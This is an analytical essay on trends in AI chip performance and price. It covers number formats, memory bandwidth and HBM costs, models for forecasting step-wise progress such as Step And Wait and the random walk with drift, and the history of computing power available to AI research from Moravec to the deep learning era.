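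Nvidia's total gains are smaller for work that needs a fixed precision. Epoch AI's series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain. By that measure, the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 shrinks to about 250-fold, or about 125-fold if the speedup from skipping zeros is excluded. Huang's law and Epoch AI's 49% a year therefore measure different quantities and can't be compared directly.

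### Which gains are hard to repeat

Complex instructions produced a 12.5-fold gain in the previous decade, but they can add little more. Dally says that preparing instructions adds only about 11% overhead in current GPUs, so eliminating it completely would make them about 1.1 times as efficient.

Number formats also can't shrink much further, since two more halvings would take them from 4 bits to 1. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Dally found that switching from 8 bits to 4 with no other changes made accuracy drop sharply. Nvidia recovered most of the loss by giving each group of 16 numbers its own scale and by clipping rare extreme values so that the 16 available values cover the range where most of the numbers lie. Dally says that clipping alone makes 4 bits almost as good as 6. The scale takes up 8 bits per group, so each number uses 4.5 bits in total.

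He thinks designers can go well below 4 bits and sees "still room for a bunch of doublings", though he concedes that some of the easy gains are gone. He is an Nvidia executive, so we should expect him to be optimistic. His forecast also depends on new inventions, whereas the move from 32 bits to 16 mostly required adopting a format that engineers already understood.

Bitcoin mining shows what can happen without those inventions. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) studied chips that only compute SHA256, the function that Bitcoin miners run repeatedly. By 2016 the chips' performance per unit of area had risen 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7, with no further contribution from design in the last two years of the data. Graphics chips followed a similar pattern. Frame rates in the paper's first five game tests rose four-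 to sixfold between 2011 and 2017, but design contributed a factor of only 0.95 to 1.44.

This is nearly the reverse of Nvidia's split. Part of the difference is accounting, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit transistors with the benefit of having more of them, while Dally counts only the improvement in performance per watt. The first chips in the Bitcoin data were also already specialized, while Nvidia's starting point, the K20X, was built for graphics and scientific computing, which left a lot to gain by adapting it to AI. SHA256 also has to be exact, so designers cannot shorten the numbers. According to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, a fixed and simple function leaves few chances to improve on a reasonable first design.

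AI developers keep changing their algorithms, which gives chip designers more ways to improve their chips. But a chip that already spends most of its energy on arithmetic with very short numbers is more like a mining chip than the K20X was, so further specialization should bring smaller gains.

### When a specialized chip pays

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains why companies built few specialized chips until improvement in general-purpose chips slowed. A specialized chip gives a one-time jump in speed, and then general-purpose chips start to catch up. From 2000 to 2004, general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year, fast enough to erase a tenfold lead in about six years. From 2008 to 2013, they improved by 8% a year, and at that rate erasing the same lead would take about thirty years.

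Their model compares one specialized chip with a series of general-purpose chips that costs the same in total. The buyer breaks even when

speed advantage = (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Here r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips, and T is the number of years the series would last. The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over those years, relative to the first one. T depends on price. If a company makes fewer specialized chips, its design costs are spread over fewer units, so each one costs more and a buyer could get more general-purpose chips for the same money.

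Thompson and Spanuth assume that designing a chip costs $30 million, making each copy costs $50, and chips are replaced every four years. At 48% yearly improvement, a company had to make about 167,000 chips for a tenfold speed advantage to pay off, and about a million for a twofold advantage. At 8%, the thresholds fall to 27,000 and 81,000.

It would be a mistake to take these numbers literally.

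At 27,000 units, each specialized chip costs about 12 times as much as a general-purpose one, so T is 46 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. The direction of the effect is more believable than the thresholds. When general-purpose chips slow down, specialized ones become a better investment, so a pause in one measure of hardware speed can help cause a jump in another.

AI chips now sell in numbers far above any of these thresholds. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Google developed the first TPU in 15 months and likened the gain to seven years of Moore's law. But a company can switch to specialized chips only once, and each later generation has to improve on a chip that is already specialized.

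### What keeps chips below their peak speed

A chip can calculate only as fast as numbers reach it, which depends on its memory capacity, its memory bandwidth and its links to other chips. Capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip, and bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second. Large models need links to carry data between chips. Dally estimated in 2023 that one copy of GPT-4's weights filled 20 GPUs.

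The table compares the H100 with the B200, a Blackwell chip that followed about two years later. The memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The arithmetic figures don't count operations the chip skips because they involve zeros.

| | H100 | B200 | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 4,500 | 2.25× | 50% |
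| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 180 | 2.25× | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 2.4× | 55% |
| Links to other chips (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2× | 41% |

Memory bandwidth kept pace with arithmetic speed in this generation, but it had fallen far behind in earlier ones. From the P100 of 2016, which could read 0.73 terabytes per second, to the B200, bandwidth grew about 11-fold, or 35% a year. Arithmetic speed at the same numerical precision grew about 106-fold, or 79% a year. The delay before requested data starts to arrive has not improved at all, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

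The effect is greatest when a chatbot writes an answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read every weight for each token. A B200 can read about 16 trillion 4-bit weights per second. With a single user, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does about 32 trillion operations per second, less than 0.4% of its 4-bit peak of 9,000 trillion. When the chip serves many users together, it can use each weight it reads for all of them, but it would need about 280 users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. This estimate excludes the separate record of each user's conversation, which the chip must also read.

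Training makes good use of a chip because it processes many tokens at once, but the chip still has to wait while it exchanges partial results and weight updates with other chips. Suppose a training run spends 60% of its time calculating and 40% waiting for data from other chips. A new chip with twice the peak arithmetic speed but the same links would cut the total time by 30%, making the run only 1.43 times as fast.

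Software can raise achieved speed with no change to the hardware. Dally reports that six months of tuning made the H100 between 2.5 and 3 times as fast on standard tests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Peak speed would have badly understated progress that year. Peak speed jumps when a new generation goes on sale, but users may get much of the benefit months later.

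### When memory became more expensive

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. For memory to keep up with arithmetic, designers have had to buy a lot more HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* puts HBM at about half the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 and about two-thirds in late 2025.

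This makes price-performance sensitive to memory prices. If memory is two-thirds of the component cost and its price rises 2.5-fold, the total cost doubles. A new chip with twice the speed and the same amount of memory would then offer no more performance per dollar of components than the old one. The chip's selling price might rise by less, because Nvidia could accept a smaller profit.

Memory prices have risen steeply. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) estimated that demand for HBM grew by more than 130% in 2025 and projected growth of over 70% in 2026. Supply could not keep up because a gigabyte of HBM takes up four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and total capacity grows by only 10 to 15% a year, according to TrendForce (2025). If manufacturers move a tenth of their capacity from standard DRAM to HBM, their total output in gigabytes falls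 by 7.5%. *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reported that the shortage had spread to virtually all kinds of memory by mid-2026.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, on shipments only about 4% larger. Revenue per unit of memory therefore rose about 4.5-fold. That figure covers all DRAM, and some of the rise may reflect a shift toward more expensive types, so it doesn't show how much more AI chip makers paid. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300 would cost between $6,900 and $12,700, compared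 with about $26,000 for an entire H100 in 2025.

Forecasters expect prices to rise more slowly, but not to fall soon. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for general-purpose DRAM add up to a further price increase of 8 to 31% over 2027. The outlook for supply is less clear. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), citing TrendForce, reported that shipments were still growing. It also reported that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, which protects some of the largest buyers.

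Even so, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total spending would grow by 50% in 2027, but by these figures spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

Computing hardware can become more expensive even while the technology improves. HBM4 carries twice as much data as its predecessor at the same clock speed, but HBM prices spiked in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in December 2025, so its 49% growth rate does not reflect that spike.

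## How to extrapolate a trend that moves in steps

Epoch AI's data on AI chips give three growth rates for performance per dollar: 6% a year before mid-2024, about 100% a year after that, and 49% a year overall. Over three years, these rates would produce gains of about 1.2-fold, 8-fold and 3.3-fold. A hundredfold gain would take 79 years at 6%, under 7 years at 100% and under 12 years at 49%.

When a trend moves in steps, the choice of which years to measure can affect the forecast more than anything else. Forecasters can either model the steps and pauses directly or treat them as noise around a steady trend.

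### The Step And Wait model

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents the Step And Wait (SAW) model, which assumes that a technology's performance stays flat for a while, jumps, and then stays flat again. Performance means the best figure for any product on sale, and any improvement in that figure, however small, counts as a step.

SAW draws the size of each step from one gamma distribution and the length of each wait from another. A gamma distribution produces only positive numbers, and its shape parameter sets how much they vary. When the shape is 1, waits are as irregular as the gaps between purely random events, and as the shape increases, they cluster more closely around the average.

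The expected size of a step also depends on the technology and its circumstances:

expected step = M × technology's own scale × e^(effect of circumstances)

M is the shape parameter, which all technologies share. The circumstances, or covariates, are the year the technology was introduced, its order of entry into its market, the number of competing technologies, the number of steps it has already taken, and its average wait so far. The formula for the expected wait has the same form. To forecast, SAW adds the expected wait to the date of the last step, raises performance by the expected step, and repeats.

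Many technologies have taken only a few steps, so their own averages are unreliable. SAW gets around this by borrowing information from the others. If we leave out the covariates, the expected next step after n observed steps is

M × (b + sum of observed steps) ÷ (M × n + a − 1)

where a and b describe how the scale varies across technologies. With no observed steps, the formula gives the average for technologies in general. As the record grows, the technology's own history takes over. Suppose M = 1, a = 3 and b = 2. A brand-new technology then has an expected first step of 2 ÷ 2 = 1. If its first three steps average only 0.4, the expected fourth step is (2 + 1.2) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.64, between its own average and the general one.

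In the fitted model, newer technologies improved in larger steps after shorter waits. Steps were smaller and waits were longer when a technology had more competitors, which fits the idea that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers.

### How well the model forecasts

Sood and colleagues tested SAW on 25 technologies with a total of 804 years of data. The technologies came from six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transmission and car batteries. None was a processor. For each technology, the researchers forecast the last five years, 2005 to 2009, using only the earlier data.

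To make the comparison fair, Sood and colleagues refitted the standard growth curves with information pooled across technologies and the same covariates as SAW. They started every forecast from the last known data point. The table shows the median error for SAW and three competing models.

| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | not applicable |
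| Logistic (S-shaped) curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors are in natural logarithms, so 0.13 is a miss of about 14% and 0.30 a miss of about 35%.

SAW clearly performs best on this measure. The second row shows that predicting no improvement for five years also beat the exponential model, with or without covariates. Many of these technologies barely changed in the test period, which favors any model that allows for flat stretches. SAW's error was zero, to two decimal places, for five of the 25 technologies because it correctly predicted no step.

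SAW lost its advantage when error was measured as a percentage of the level each technology had reached. With covariates, its error was 7%, the same as for the exponential and two S-shaped curves, while the no-change forecast had an error of 6%.

SAW and the exponential are also closer on individual technologies than their medians suggest. In the errors with covariates that Sood and colleagues list, SAW came closer than the exponential for 13 of 25 technologies. Its mean error works out to 0.41, against 0.42 for the exponential. SAW's median error doesn't reflect the size of its largest misses. It was off by more than 0.5 for seven technologies, including LEDs, laser printers and fiber optics, and the exponential did better on all seven. For semiconductor memory, one of the seven and the closest technology in the sample to an AI chip, SAW missed by 0.86 and the exponential by 0.78.

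So the test supports the view that technologies often pause and that forecasters should expect this. It gives much less reason to use SAW for a technology that is improving quickly.

### What a short record does to a growth rate

SAW's estimates still help show how steps distort a trend. For semiconductor memory, the mean step is 0.91 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold, and the mean wait between steps is five years. The long-run growth rate is the mean step divided by the mean wait, which is 0.91 ÷ 5 = 0.18 a year, or about 20%.

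Suppose the steps come exactly on schedule and a forecaster has three years of data. Two times in five, the data contain no step, and measured growth is zero. The other three times, they contain one step, and measured growth is 0.91 ÷ 3 = 0.30 a year, or about 35%. Neither figure matches the true rate of 20%. Over the next ten years, two steps will improve the technology about 6-fold, but the forecaster will predict either no improvement or a 21-fold gain.

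A longer record helps because one step more or less matters less:

| Length of record | Steps it may contain | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 or 1 | 0% or 35% |
| 8 years | 1 or 2 | 12% or 26% |
| 22 years | 4 or 5 | 18% or 23% |

When steps are regular, the error in the measured rate is at most the size of one step divided by the length of the record. It also helps to measure between matching points in the cycle, such as from just after one step to just after a later one. A single cycle measured this way would give the right rate if the waits between steps were all equal, but real waits vary, so a forecaster needs several cycles.

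The numbers for semiconductor memory are uncertain. The series starts in 2002, so the estimates depend heavily on data from other technologies. An ordinary exponential fitted to the same series also gives 0.26 a year instead of 0.18.

Processors provide more direct evidence of starts and stops. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel offered each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves in which transistor density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. If density rises exactly tenfold in six years and then stays flat for three, it grows by 47% a year during the rise but by 29% a year over the whole cycle. A six-year record could therefore cover only the rise and overstate long-run growth.

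It is uncertain whether the six waves are real. A curve with more bends will always fit past data better, so Burg and Ausubel used a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. Six waves scored −46, compared with −26 for exponential growth with one change of rate, but a simpler curve with two long waves scored −40. The procedure used to find the waves was also designed to favor flat stretches. The data come from one company at a time, and a single company's product launches may be more uneven than progress across the industry. Unlike Sood and colleagues, Burg and Ausubel did not test their curve on years that were not used to fit it.

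The 49% growth rate is the best of the three for looking ahead because it includes both a flat stretch and a jump. But the AI chip data cover only three years and one large step, the switch to Blackwell.

### Treating the steps as noise

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, do without steps altogether. They take the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, and assume that

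y this year = y last year + μ + random shock

This model is a random walk with drift. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change and is negative when costs fall. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks.

Extrapolating a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that an unusually good year is a temporary departure, so the next point should fall back toward the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent, and the forecast starts from wherever the technology is now. The random walk seems right for chips, since a faster chip stays on the market after its launch, and a delayed one doesn't make later chips improve faster to catch up.

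Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the first and last data points alone:

estimated drift = (last value − first value) ÷ m

Here m is the number of yearly changes in the record. In Epoch AI's quarterly averages, performance per dollar rose from 0.92 to 2.32 in 2.75 years, so this method gives growth of about 40% a year. That is below Epoch AI's central estimate of 49%, but within its range of uncertainty. When progress comes in steps, two reasonable methods can give noticeably different growth rates for the same period.

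The advantage of the random walk is that it also tells the forecaster how wrong to expect to be. For a forecast τ years ahead,

average of (error ÷ estimated K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula has three parts:

- **τ** comes from the new shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast date. No amount of past data can remove it.
- **τ²/m** comes from getting the drift slightly wrong. The mistake repeats every year, so its square grows with τ², but a longer record makes it smaller.
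- **(m − 1)/(m − 3)** allows for the fact that K is also an estimate. It equals 2 when m is 5 and is close to 1 for a long record.

The first two parts are equal when τ equals m. When a forecast covers a longer period than the record, a wrong growth rate is a bigger problem than new surprises.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, or about 39%, with a volatility of 0.24. The table applies the formula to these figures, treating K as known, which removes the (m − 1)/(m − 3) factor. Each entry is the factor by which a forecast would typically miss (one standard deviation).

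| Length of record | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly changes | 1.7× | 3.7× | 11× |
| 10 yearly changes | 1.6× | 2.9× | 6.4× |
| 37 yearly changes | 1.5× | 2.4× | 3.8× |

These cost errors are large, but they translate into fairly small errors in timing, which is encouraging for anyone estimating when hardware will reach a milestone. At the average rate, transistors became about 150 times cheaper in ten years, so a 2.4-fold error in cost corresponds to only about 1.7 years of progress.

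Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from past dates, using the six latest years of data at each date, and checking the results. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies whose costs were falling. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Once they allowed for this, the model fitted well. The typical 2.4-fold miss in the table would then rise to a little over threefold.

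Longer records reduced forecast errors about as much as expected if growth rates are stable, at least for records of up to 16 years, the longest that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. Over long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had enough data to check this.

One would expect multiyear waves like those Burg and Ausubel describe to produce runs of good and bad years. The runs may also be partly an artifact, because many yearly figures are annual averages, and averaging spreads a sudden change across two years. By contrast, if steps were perfectly regular, a long wait would mean that a step was due, so the technology would be more predictable than a random walk.

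Another possible improvement is to extrapolate from cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so weak demand could explain a pause. But this doesn't seem to help forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on Wright's law and on Moore's law usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

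Nobody has compared SAW and Farmer and Lafond's random walk on the same data. The exponential that SAW was tested against was similar to the random walk, since it also started from the last known point and grew at a constant rate. The random walk's output is more useful for AI forecasting, because someone who wants to know when a certain amount of computing will become affordable needs a range of dates, and Farmer and Lafond have checked how wide that range should be. Their data also cover processors better than SAW's do, with 38 years of data on transistors and 37 on DRAM.

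### Do the steps average out over decades?

Both methods assume that progress, though irregular, has a stable average rate. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has offered a reason to believe this. He argues that whenever a technology approaches a barrier, engineers invent a new one that gets past it, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially even as each technology levels off. He also expects the growth rate to rise, because better computers and more knowledge help people build the next generation.

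The first part of this argument is fairly uncontroversial. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on computing for genetics, also describes Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation. But S-curves add up to a steady exponential only if they arrive at regular intervals and each multiplies performance by a similar factor. If every new technology brings a tenfold gain and one arrives every nine years, growth averages 29% a year. If they start arriving every 18 years, growth falls to 14%. New technologies keep arriving in the second case, but a forecast based on the old rate would be far too high.

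*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) has the longest record. It covers 253 computing devices and compares them with a person using pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Computing passed through seven stages: manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. By the early 2000s, performance had improved over manual computing by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

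The record after the Second World War supports Kurzweil. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, reports that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Growth continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and when microprocessors replaced computers built from separate transistors.

Nordhaus found that computing efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before World War II, or about 2.3% a year, even though mechanical calculators replaced manual arithmetic and electromechanical machines followed. Someone in 1940 who extrapolated that trend would have expected computers to improve about fourfold by 2001. They actually improved 55% a year, or about 400 billion-fold over the period.

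Averaging over the earlier steps would not have fixed that forecast, because the rate changed. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that, over a long enough period, every relevant measure of performance appears to improve faster than exponentially, so its growth rate rises. Farmer and Lafond cite this kind of evidence as a sign that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

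The rate can also fall. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett Institute, extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It matches the prices of general-purpose processors (CPUs) to their standard benchmark scores, then adds GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much people used each type, so they tried different assumptions. In one, GPUs grow from 1% of computing in 2006 to about half by 2022, while in another they reach only 5%.

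The table converts their results, which they give as base-10 logarithms, into the yearly growth in computing per dollar.

| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Mix with rapid switch to GPUs | Mix with slow switch to GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% | no data | 57% | 57% |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 39% (from 2006) | 23% | 23% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21% | 21% | 4% |

The last row partly supports the succession argument. CPUs nearly stopped improving per dollar after 2015, but growth for the mix with a rapid switch to GPUs only fell from 23% to 21%. AI developers were among the buyers who switched, so for them a new technology did take over from an old one. However, nothing made up for the earlier drop from 57% to 23%, and GPUs themselves improved about half as fast after 2015 as before.

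Coyle and Hampton write in their abstract that the decline in the cost of computing has slowed only since the mid-2010s, but their cost results also show a large slowdown after 2005.

The CPU column averages four benchmarks that disagree, and the relevant ones for neural networks are the two that measure how much work a system can do in parallel. After 2015, computing per dollar grew by 10 to 12% a year on those two, but fell by 13% a year on one that measures how fast a system finishes a single floating-point task. Coyle and Hampton also measured GPUs by their ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out most of the gains AI gets from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

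### Telling a pause from a lower rate

A pause between steps and a lasting drop in the growth rate look the same at first, but they lead to very different errors. Suppose a forecaster knows the correct long-run rate for the memory example but doesn't expect the next step to be late. The forecast is too high by a factor of about 2.5 until the step arrives. If later steps then come at the usual intervals, the forecast stays early by a fixed number of years.

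An error in the growth rate compounds. Someone who assumed in 2005 that CPU computing per dollar would keep growing by 57% a year would have overestimated it by a factor of 11 by 2015 and about 200 by 2022.

The more regular the waits between steps are, the sooner a forecaster can conclude from flat performance that the rate has fallen. Suppose the waits average five years. If they follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 1, about 14% last longer than ten years, and after four years without a step, the expected remaining wait is still five years. If the shape is 4, only about 4% last longer than ten years, so a decade without progress is good evidence that the rate has fallen. Most technologies have too few recorded steps to distinguish these two cases.

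Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, faced this problem when she checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at its usual pace. A tenfold fall in price had taken about four years over the previous couple of decades, but now seemed to take about 12. That is equivalent to annual growth in computing per dollar slowing from roughly 78% to 21%. Grace called the result tentative because her sources conflicted and used different measures. Coyle and Hampton's figure for GPUs from 2015 to 2022 is also 21%, so the slowdown she noticed was probably real and lasted for years.

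The lower rate may not have been permanent, though. At 21% a year, performance per dollar would have risen about 1.8-fold in the three years after 2022, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year implies a 3.3-fold gain. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's series covers only AI chips and weights them by what buyers spent. Still, a forecaster who had assumed the lower rate would continue would probably have underestimated how much AI hardware improved.

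Forecasters often know why progress has stalled, so they can use the cause as well as the curve. When leakage stopped clock speeds from rising, waiting would not remove the obstacle, so it was sensible to forecast a lower rate. The flat stretch in AI chips before mid-2024, by contrast, occurred simply because Blackwell had not yet reached buyers in volume.

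## Why the computing power AI receives can diverge from chip speed

A better chip helps AI only if someone buys it for AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers improved enormously, but a typical AI program ran no faster, because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. Since about 2010 developers have moved to more expensive machines, and the computing power they use has grown much faster than chips have improved.

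### Thirty years at a million instructions per second

In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) traced the machines that AI researchers used in each decade and measured their speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10,000,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | Mainframe | $1,000,000 | about 1 MIPS |
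| Early 1980s | Minicomputer | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990s | Personal computer | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS in 1993, over 100 in 1997 |

From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, the price of a machine fell a thousandfold while its speed stayed the same. A dollar therefore bought about a thousand times as much speed, a doubling every 2.3 years, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. Machines got no faster because spending per machine fell as fast as price-performance rose.

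Individual AI programs gained no computing power for decades, which Moravec blames on funding. The US government spent lavishly on AI after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, then cut back after the Vietnam War. The field as a whole did gain computing power over those decades, because the number of AI computers grew greatly.

Around 1990 the price of a research machine stopped falling. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's chart, AI programs then got the full benefit of better chips, and their computing power doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Moravec credits this growth with a sudden run of successes in reading text, recognizing speech and driving. Mobile robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country by the late 1990s.

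Chess was the main exception to the stall. Computer companies wanted the prestige of a winning program, so they lent their best machines. Some supercomputers played chess while their makers tested them for delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories. Moravec rates Deep Blue's chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 30,000 times what an ordinary AI researcher had in 1997. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily from 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. In his caption to *The big freeze*, another version of the chart, Moravec adds petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering as exceptions, where the returns justified the largest computers.

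### Does the stall explain AI's slow decades?

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec concluded that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose hardware he meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a government could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the best computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that the best computers had also stopped improving. But Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer, before 1990.

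Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had the money for a real supercomputer. A few AI laboratories had Connection Machines, but the processors communicated too slowly for most of their work. When he tried his own robot program on one in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation ran at 20.

Moravec worked through Hanson's proposal. He assumed that computing halves in price every year, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would get there in year 20. If the same budget instead paid for 125 researchers with eight times the computing power each, they could finish in year 17, and ten researchers with a hundred times the power each could finish in year 14. A hundredfold increase in computing saves only six or seven years because chips would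 deliver the same increase in that time anyway. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, since many advances depend on luck and more researchers have more chances.

Hanson answered that the model needed a production function, a formula for how fast researchers make discoveries given their number and their machines. He pointed out that if adding researchers never had diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

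His other objection was to Moravec's choice of examples, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there, and had gone into fields where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in the fields Moravec chose would track hardware even if better hardware didn't help the others. Moravec answered that those researchers had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power.

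In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. This seems to contradict Moravec, since it implies that training compute grew about 120,000-fold over the thirty years when he said the computing power available to AI had stalled.

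The two accounts are compatible if later programs ran for longer. On the trend line, a milestone system took about 700,000 operations to train in 1960 and about 80 billion in 1990. If each operation takes one instruction, a 1 MIPS machine would finish the 1960 training in under a second and the 1990 training in about a day. Running a program for a day is much easier on one's own workstation than on a mainframe shared with a department. The calculation is rough, because an arithmetic operation often takes several instructions and the trend is based on only 19 systems over 58 years.

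Still, if training a leading system took less than a second of machine time in 1960, slow processors weren't holding back machine learning then. A robot, however, has to process each image before the next one arrives, so it can't make up for a slow computer by running longer. Moravec's explanation is therefore convincing for robotics and for real-time vision and speech, but weak for learning and reasoning. In the same exchange, the computer scientist Duch offered Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample from reasoning. The project had emphasized how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and not much came of it.

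Whatever caused the slow progress, the stall is evidence against using hardware speed as a proxy. Someone in the mid-1960s who correctly predicted price-performance and assumed that AI programs would benefit in full would have overestimated the programs' speed a thousandfold by the late 1980s.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected AI researchers to keep waiting for cheap machines. The best experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would dedicate one to building an artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Companies eventually paid more than he expected.

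### Graphics chips before and after 2012

AI researchers can also leave good hardware unused. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for general-purpose programming of graphics chips, in 2007. Sevilla and colleagues cite two earlier papers, one from 2005 on the usefulness of graphics chips for machine learning and one from 2006 on training an image-recognition network with them. In 2009 a Stanford group used graphics chips for a network with 100 million parameters, and in 2010 and 2011 a Swiss group used them to improve substantially on the best results in handwritten digit recognition.

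Most of the field switched to graphics chips only after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Its network was no larger than some earlier ones, and people had been training on graphics chips for at least six years. AlexNet's contribution was a result on a prominent test that other researchers could not ignore. Until then, the field had a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that exists but that software does not yet fully use.

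Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start of the deep learning era because researchers commonly trained large models on graphics chips by then. The choice of year makes little difference to their growth rates. They also found that training compute began growing much faster at the transition, without a sudden jump.

| Systems | Period | Number of systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
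| All milestones | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Large-scale | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

Coyle and Hampton found that general-purpose processors were improving more slowly by this time. Graphics chips did better, but even their growth in computing per dollar up to 2015 was less than a quarter of the growth in training compute for regular-scale systems, measured on a logarithmic scale. Because growth in training compute sped up while hardware growth slowed, a forecaster who relied on the hardware trend would have wrongly expected growth in training compute to slow too.

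The large-scale systems in the last row began with AlphaGo and used a hundred to a thousand times as much compute as the existing trend implied. No chip improved that much in 2015. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the jump to a drastic change in funding, as large companies began to pay for flagship projects. They cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, cost $35 million.

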